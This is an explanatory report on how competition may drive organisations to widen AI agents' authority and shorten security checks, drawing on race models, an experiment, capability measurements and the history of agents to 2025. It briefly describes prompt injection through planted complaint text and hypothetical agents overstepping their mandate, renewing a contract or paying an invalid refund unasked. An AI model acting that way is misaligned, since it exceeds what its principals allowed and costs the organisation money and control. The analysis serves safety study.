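# How competition affects the authority given to AI agents and the speed of their deployment

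## What authority an AI agent holds and what is checked before it is granted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a company's email or payment system, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they sell agents or the models that drive them. A deploying organisation is a company or public body that uses an agent on its own systems. It must decide the agent's authority, meaning which data the agent can reach and which actions it can take without a person's approval.

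AI agents have become much more capable since 2023. A common claim is that fear of competitors leads organisations to give their agents more authority and to deploy them before they have been fully checked. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because authority and speed of deployment can both increase for reasons unrelated to competition.

### One agent at four levels of authority

Take an invented online shop that sets an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

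At the first level, the agent drafts a reply, and an employee edits and sends it. The agent needs credentials (the passwords or digital keys that open a system) to read the customer's messages and order history, but none to change anything. A bad draft takes the employee a minute to fix. The larger risk is that an agent able to open every customer's file may copy one customer's address into a reply to another, which nobody can take back once it is sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, describes nearly the same case. By the time an employee approves the reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records, and approval does not block other permitted routes by which the data could leave.

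At the second level the agent prepares the refund and an employee allows it through an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action before the agent takes it. The agent now needs a credential for the payment system. A careless click costs one wrong refund, which the shop can try to recover at the price of an annoyed customer. Much depends on where the prompt sits. If the payment system rejects any refund without an employee's approval, the agent cannot get round it. If the agent holds a credential that works without approval, and merely has instructions to ask first, the shop is relying on the agent to follow them. (In 2026 some coding tools let software answer such prompts, a setting known as automatic approval.)

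At the third level, the agent issues refunds below $50 on its own. Its credential lets it pay out money, up to a cap that the payment system should enforce. No single mistake costs more than $50, but an agent that misreads the returns policy may misread it in every case. If it issues 2,000 wrong refunds over a weekend, the shop must recover up to $100,000 from 2,000 people. Fraudsters can also profit at this level from prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. A fraudster can hide instructions in a complaint and send it a thousand times. The shop therefore needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a cap on each one.

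Even with both, a limit on the amount does not control what the agent spends the money on. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The agent may be permitted to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. Similarly, the refund agent could pay $45 to a customer with no valid claim to end the complaint.

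At the fourth level, the agent corrects invoices, cancels charges and updates bank details on its own. It needs a credential with write access to the billing database. An error can now affect every account, and it spreads to the shop's bookkeeping, tax returns and debt collection because they use the same records. The shop can restore a backup if it knows when the error began, but this also erases the correct changes made since then. The agent may also have overwritten the records an employee would check to find the mistake.

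OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the refund agent, this effect is limited to one day's total of small refunds at the third level but extends to the whole billing system at the fourth, even though the model may be the same at both levels.

### Three kinds of check

Developers test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. They do most of this pre-release testing themselves and sometimes bring in outsiders such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its measurements, explains why even one kind of test takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect the model to its tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of tasks. They then run the model six times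 on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but the test software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

Outside testers also need information and approval that only the developer can give. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to be confident that the results of its GPT-5 evaluation were not misleading (*Progress Report*, 2025). When METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

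None of this testing covers the shop's own refund policy or billing database. The deploying organisation's security staff examine those in a security review, which assesses a system's access, its weaknesses and the damage it could do before it goes into use. They trace each path from text an outsider could have written, such as a complaint, to an action that matters, such as a payment, and look for safeguards that would block it. They also plant malicious instructions in realistic messages and see what happens. The work is slow because the danger often comes from combinations of permissions. Access to customer files and the ability to send email are each a risk, but together they create a way to leak data. If a supplier runs the agent on its own computers, the reviewers must also ask the supplier for evidence about parts they cannot inspect. Surveys from 2026 suggest that organisations grant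 access faster than they can review it.

Access controls are the settings that determine what each credential gives access to. The shop's system administrators maintain them with whoever runs the payment and billing systems. Their goal is least privilege, which means that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. The refund agent, for example, would get a credential that opens one customer's file and expires when the case ends. The opposite of least privilege is standing access, where credentials stay valid after the task they were issued for. Administrators can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

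Narrow access takes time to build because somebody has to work out what each task needs and set up a way to issue and cancel short-lived credentials. If the billing system offers only "read everything" and "change everything", the shop must first build something in between. Administrators also have to test the shutdown process. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave a credential valid in another service, and cancelling the credential does not stop work already under way.

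### Why a completed check can expire

A review describes an agent as it was when the reviewers examined it, but its tools and data can change afterward. For example, a connector (the software that links an agent to another program) that can only read data today may be able to change records after an update. OpenAI's guide advises blocking the new action until the person responsible has reviewed it. Similarly, if the shop starts adding suppliers' emails to its case files, that gives attackers a new place to plant instructions, even though nobody has changed the agent itself.

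A new model is harder to judge because it can do better on average but worse on particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A shop that has learned which refund cases its agent handles well cannot assume that the next model will handle the same cases well.

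OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new environment to run in. This is demanding at the current pace of model releases. METR added six models to its tracker between 4 February and 8 May 2026 and still had no measurement for three other recent ones. A company that always switched to the strongest model and took six weeks to review each switch would rarely be running a model it had finished reviewing.

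### How fast capability has risen

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

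p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is. It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in the revised series that METR (2026) published in January. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January revision, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

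The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. When METR enlarged its task set for that revision, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold gain may not always represent the same amount of progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Raising the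 horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The bigger problem for the refund agent is the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Real work is messier, and models do worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In October they succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, though tasks of that length are well within the range where METR's horizon would predict success more than half the time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none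 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He may be right about the forecasts, but OpenAI's estimates show success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

METR has moved towards the same concern. The title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the update's tasks that call for judgement, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

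A shop would also want an agent to succeed far more than half the time before letting it pay out money. METR does not publish a horizon at 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks. The measured rise is good evidence that agents can do more, but it is of little help in choosing between the third and fourth levels of authority.

### The claim as four links

The claim about competition connects capability to haste in four steps, and each step could fail independently. The claim depends on competitive pressure, meaning the expected loss of customers, revenue or standing if a rival deploys first or grants its agents more authority.

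| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable agent makes delegation worth more | With a better model and the same authority, the shop saves more working hours after counting the time spent on supervision | Checking and correcting the agent's work uses up the gain |
| Rivals make waiting cost more | Shops that hold back lose customers or contracts to shops that deployed sooner | Late adopters lose nothing, or gain by avoiding others' mistakes |
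| Organisations therefore grant more authority | Authority widens soon after a rival's move, with the same model and the same safety record | Monopolies and public bodies widen it just as fast |
| They also shorten the checks | Managers cut or postpone reviews and give a rival's launch as the reason | Reviews get shorter because the tools improve, and still cover everything |

OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These researchers evidently value agents, but they work for a company that sells them, and heavy use does not show how much authority the agents had.

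The third and fourth links need separate evidence because a shop can move its agent up to the third level after a full review, or leave it at the second level and skip the review. An overdue review is weak evidence of haste, since a new model or an updated connector can make even a careful organisation's review out of date.

Habit, convenience, growing trust and poor access-control tools would produce much the same pattern without competition. An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds gets used to approving them and stops reading the next one, so the agent gains authority in practice though its settings haven't changed. Convenience matters too, because one broad credential takes less work to set up than twenty narrow ones. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools, though this is a supplier's advice and OpenAI gives no data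 for it. Growing trust may be entirely reasonable, and in the same guide OpenAI advises organisations to consider widening what an agent can do as they gather evidence that its limits work. Poor access-control tools can leave an organisation to choose between giving an agent too much access and giving it none.

These explanations predict different things. If the cause is habit, scrutiny should fade the longer an agent is used, whether or not the organization has competitors. If it is convenience, agents should have broad access from the first day. If it is trust, authority should follow the agent's record and shrink after a serious error. If it is poor tools, access should narrow once better ones arrive, however fierce the competition. If it is competitive pressure, authority should widen and reviews should shrink after a rival's launch, and these changes should be smallest where there are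 no rivals.

In practice, competition and convenience can both contribute to the same decision. A manager worried about a rival's launch date has a stronger reason to accept a broad credential that was convenient anyway, and the record of the credential is not enough to tell her apart from a manager who was merely busy. Identifying the effect of competition requires evidence about the decision, such as internal messages or the dates on which reviews began and stopped, or a comparison with similar organisations under less pressure.

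## Models of technology races, and an experiment that tested them

Researchers were modelling the link between competition and shorter checks years before companies sold AI agents. A mathematical model can show what conditions must hold for a sensible company to cut corners, though not whether any company is doing so. Readers can then check whether the market for agents meets those conditions.

### A race to build the first system

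*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

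A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with haste. At µ = 2, the gap between the best and the worst possible team is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

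Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. However, it also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so that

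*s* = µ / (*en*),

or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. Extra rivals lower this figure because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its wins more dangerous.

Under the second information condition, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams cut their precautions to compensate. Under the third, everyone's capability is public. If the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can deter the runner-up from overtaking only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*e*, so a narrow lead forces it to take few precautions.

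With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team can use it to work out when cutting corners will be to its advantage. Public trackers such as METR's bring today's developers closer to the situation in the bottom row, although a test score is weak evidence of how close a rival is to a release.

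Adding rivals can also reduce the danger in this model. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in some cases where µ and *e* are both low.

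In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

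Both models describe a single race with a finish line and a disaster that hits everyone. By contrast, a shop choosing an agent to handle refunds is in ongoing competition with rivals that launch new services every few months, and most of the damage from a bad agent falls on the shop and its customers.

### A race run in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) came closer to this situation by modeling a race of many steps, in which companies can react to one another. At each step a company plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe play has a cost and moves at speed 1, while Unsafe play avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *v*. The first company to complete a step gets a small benefit, and the first to complete the last step gets a much larger prize. A company that always plays Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays Unsafe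 half the time, the probability is *p*/2. An unsafe step may also be detected, in which case the company earns nothing from that step.

Han and colleagues simulated companies that always played Safe, always played Unsafe, or started Safe and then copied the rival's last move. They let the companies imitate whichever strategy was earning more, and calculated which strategies became common.

When the prize is large and close, two thresholds matter. Two unsafe companies share the prize *v* times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would do better by playing Safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe company gets half the prize if the rival is safe and nothing if the rival is unsafe. An unsafe company gets the whole prize if the rival is safe and half if the rival is unsafe, so on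 average it gets three times as much, *v* times sooner. Safe play therefore spreads by imitation only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger alone is enough to make companies play Safe. Below 0.33, playing Unsafe leaves the racing companies better off on average. Between the two, they would all gain from playing Safe but drift into playing Unsafe. In a short race, Han and colleagues find that regulation helps only in this middle range. However, they measure welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a shopper whose bank details leak.

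The result changes if the prize is far away. At *p* = 0.6, unsafe companies take over a short race, but safe and conditional ones take over a very long race, because the steady income from each step matters more than the prize and unsafe play puts that income at risk. Selling agents to businesses looks more like the long race, since revenue comes in every month and the competition has no defined end. But a developer who believes that the next two or three models will settle the market will act as if the race were short, even if that belief is wrong.

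### The two-player game in numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns this kind of race into a game played for money. Two players each run a company and simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Each player earns 1 in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

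The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end wins 100, or each player gets 50 if they are tied. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The loser keeps the earnings from the rounds and faces no setback.

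If both players pick one option and stick to it, a player can expect to earn:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Unsafe | (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − *p*) = 121.6(1 − *p*) | (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − *p*) = 68(1 − *p*) |

Against a safe rival, Safe is the better reply if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, it is better only if 5.4 is at least 68(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.921. Fernández Domingos and Han used three values of *p* in their experiment:

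| Maximum setback risk *p* | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |

At 0.1, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The players have no reason to regret it either, since two unsafe players earn 61.2 each and two safe ones earn 59. (Safe becomes better for the pair once *p* passes 0.132.)

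The claim about competition fits the case of *p* = 0.6. Two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players earn only 27.2 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone. An unsafe player who switches to Safe while the rival stays unsafe drops to 5.4. Safe is the better choice only for a player who is at least 68% sure that the rival will play Safe too. At *p* = 0.9 the same two equilibria exist, but the player needs to be only 3% sure.

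When players can react to each other, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, copy the safe player from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round game at *p* = 0.6, that rival has a setback risk of less than 7% and an expected payoff of about 103. In equilibrium at 0.1 and 0.6, players open with Unsafe and keep playing it against each other. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is for players to start with Safe and then copy their rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind throughout, never wins, and so never faces the setback.

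That last result depends on the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. In a real market, a shop that deploys a badly checked agent a month after its rivals can still lose its customers' data.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. The prize was worth £2. The main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

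The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, filing them before they collected the data. They expected more Safe play when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be linked to how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

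The researchers added the 10% risk level after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players at this level chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference is significant in a simple comparison, but the 10% games took place later, and 69% of their players came from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the three levels do not differ significantly.

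The theory predicted the players' behaviour much less well than their averages might suggest. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%, but real players hardly reacted when the risk rose from 60% to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han got their best fit by assuming that payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread.

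Neither hypothesis was supported, so they looked for patterns from one round to the next. The strongest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on that move is 0.607, with a p-value of 0.002 (the p-value is the chance of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link). The odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

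The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. The coefficient on being one step ahead is −0.296, so each step behind raises the odds of Unsafe play by about a third. Its p-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out each player's first move. The −0.296 figure also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates add up to +0.170, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. One difficulty is that players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so a habitually unsafe player will often be in the lead.

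Even the stronger finding is less certain in the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. In that model, the coefficient on the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the p-value for race position is 0.064. Both p-values are just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

An exploratory result like this is a good reason to run another experiment. Researchers who search a rich dataset after the main tests have failed have many patterns to choose from, and a p-value does not account for that search. The researchers also point out that each move depends on the whole history of the game, so the regression cannot show that one player's move caused the other's.

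More importantly, the study compared levels of danger but gave every player a rival, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely without one. A stronger test would include some players with no rival and pair others with a computer that chooses its moves at random. The experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that companies copy each other's haste, but it is very little evidence of how much haste competition causes, particularly because its "companies" were individuals playing for a couple of pounds, with no customers, security staff or lawyers.

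### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues first reproduced the human results (0.606 for the rival's last move, compared with 0.607 in the original), then gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

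GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average for choosing Unsafe, but its choices followed a different pattern. In a statistical model that used five facts about the game to predict the next choice, the rival's last move was the best predictor for people, with 48% of the predictive weight. It had 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet chose Unsafe far less often than people did. Opus followed the theory's predictions more closely than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

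It is doubtful how much of this is strategy. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Changing the description of the executive a model was playing from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way, whereas a person's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference.

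The researchers also ran games with three, four and five players, which bear on the prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. There is no steady rise, but adding players also changes the payoffs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. None of these results show how companies would behave. They are more relevant to anyone who plans to let an agent make such choices, since one sentence in its instructions may affect its decisions more than the risks of the situation do.

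### Whether the assumptions fit AI agents

The argument that competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety assumes that safety work slows developers down, that the first mover gains the most, and that customers do not pay for safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were working at OpenAI at the time, discuss these assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They offer arguments but no measurements.

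The easiest of these to accept is that safety work reduces speed. Askell and colleagues point out that testing and research into possible harm use money and staff that could have gone into building the product faster. Safety work slows a company down if it does less for speed than the other things the company could do. METR's one to two weeks for a single kind of test fits this, and so does the slow tracing of permissions in a security review. But the numbers in the game, where Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, are invented. Some controls that delay the launch may also save time later. For example, once a payment system enforces a cap on refunds, the shop can stop approving each one by hand.

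The size of the reward for being first is much less certain. A company that leads can gain from patents and secrecy, hire scarce researchers before others do and make it harder for customers to switch. Companies that follow can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that moving late often brings greater advantages, and they accept that their own assumption of a first-mover advantage may be false. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They add that a race without a finish line can still put pressure on companies that are close together, but that a company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

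The result of the two-player game depends heavily on this assumption. If each player received 50 at the end regardless of who was ahead, with everything else unchanged, Safe would earn 59 against a safe rival and 55.4 against an unsafe one, while Unsafe would earn 71.6(1 − *p*) and 68(1 − *p*). Safe would become the better choice against either rival once *p* passed 0.185, and the trap at *p* = 0.6 would disappear. Whether competition over AI agents resembles the original game or this version depends on how many customers a company loses for good by launching six months late, and that number can't be derived from any of the models.

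Nobody in the game pays extra for a safe product, but Askell and colleagues argue that competition can reward reliability. If buyers can tell which product is safer, they will avoid the dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that releases an unsafe product also risks its reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation, and it has more reason to take those risks into account if it expects to deal with the same customers for years. In the game at *p* = 0.6, a safe company would need to earn about 22 more over the whole race, roughly a fifth of the prize, for Safe to be the better choice even against an unsafe rival. At *p* = 0.1, it would need about 56 more.

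Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make drug companies bear more of the consequences of their failures. They doubt that these forces are as strong in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge a complex model, and its developer may not understand it well either. Much of the harm can fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and regulators may struggle to keep up with the technology. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI wrote that many companies believe they cannot risk waiting until a product is safe because a competitor might beat them to market, but it gave no evidence of how common that belief was.

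Buyers of AI agents may be better placed than most consumers. They are often companies with security staff, and they pay for many of the agents' mistakes themselves. A shop whose agent issues 2,000 wrong refunds will notice, and a supplier with a better record has a chance to win its business. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop may never find out, and the person harmed did not choose the supplier. Competition should therefore do more to prevent wrong refunds than leaked addresses.

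## 2023 to 2025: agents go from asking first to acting alone

The first AI agents to attract wide attention appeared in 2023 and asked for permission before every action. By the end of 2025, a programmer could let an agent run commands on a computer and connected systems without approving any of the commands. Competition may have contributed to this change, but agents also became useful enough to make constant approval a nuisance.

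### Early agents and their limits

Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, was posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023 by a developer known as Significant Gravitas, according to Digital Trends. The program gave a goal to OpenAI's GPT-4, carried out the command the model proposed, sent back the result and repeated. By default, it paused after each action. According to *Auto GPT*, a copy of the project's early instructions, the user typed "y" to allow one command, "y -5" to allow the next five or "n" to quit.

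Users could also turn off Auto-GPT's requests for approval by running it in "continuous mode". Its user guide marks this mode as not recommended, because the program might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. A separate setting restricted the agent to files in its own folder. The project now labels this version "classic".

Anyone could therefore give an agent very wide authority in 2023, but the agent could do little with it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), which OpenAI published that December, described GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. It also pointed out that an agent must get a long series of actions right, so rare errors add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by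 itself 100 times). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

Agents still failed often in October 2024, when Anthropic released "computer use", a feature that lets a model operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, or 22.0% when it could take more steps. People generally score 70–75%, according to a company statement in The Stack (2024). The model had trouble with scrolling and dragging, and Anthropic advised programmers to start with low-risk tasks. It completed 69.2% of the retail tasks in TAU-bench, a test of how well agents use tools, so a shop with refund cases of similar difficulty could have expected it to fail about three in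 ten. METR's time horizons have risen so far since then that these scores are now only of historical interest.

Most organisations that used agents in 2024 gave them little authority. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of AI Agents* (2024) and found that 51% had agents in real use. Very few let an agent read, write and delete freely. Most either limited it to reading or required a person's approval for significant actions, such as changing or deleting data. Respondents ranked the quality of agents' work as the main limit on their use of agents, far ahead of cost and safety.

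This suggests that unreliability held agents back more than policy did, but the two are hard to separate. A company may require approval because its agent makes mistakes. The question was also about deploying more agents rather than giving each one more authority. In addition, 60% of respondents worked in technology.

### Predictions from 2023

Some researchers expected these limits to disappear as agents improved. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that competition would drive people to hand more and more decisions to AI. Natural selection requires variation, some continuity between generations, and variants that spread at different rates. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, reuse what worked before and imitate successful rivals. He argues that an agent with fewer constraints has more options and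 will tend to outperform the others, so companies that refuse to use such agents will lose to those that do.

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. In it, people check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks for efficiency. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and may give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

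The story combines two causes, growing trust and competition. People who drop their checks after an agent has worked well for a long time are acting on trust, and a monopoly's managers might do the same. Competition is the cause when a company would rather keep its checks but drops them because it is losing business to a company that already has. Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar weakness. He blames competition for the move from programs with readable rules to neural networks that even their developers do not fully understand, but the networks could also do far more, so developers might have switched without competition.

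*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives examples from business. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today". In an internal email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Schillace gave urgency as a reason to postpone repairs, but he did not name a rival in the quoted words, and nobody was deciding how much authority to give an agent.

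Older examples in the same work include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to develop in only 25 months as imports took a growing share of the American market. Its fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Such cases show that companies facing competition sometimes cut corners with terrible results, but not how often they do so, because Hendrycks and his colleagues chose cases that had ended badly.

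Shavit and colleagues made a narrower prediction about what they called "adoption races". They imagined coding agents that write software quickly but occasionally introduce a serious security flaw. If a software company thinks a competitor is using these agents without supervision, it may feel it has to do the same or lose customers. Every company then becomes vulnerable to attack, though each would have preferred to go slower. This is the same trap as in the two-player game at a setback risk of 0.6. A false belief about a rival would be enough to start such a race. The agents' good average performance adds to the risk, because people under pressure can overlook rare failures.

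They also expected price competition to weaken monitoring. A company can have a second AI model watch what an agent does, but a second model as large as the first may double the running cost. Companies that sell agents might therefore reduce monitoring to undercut one another.

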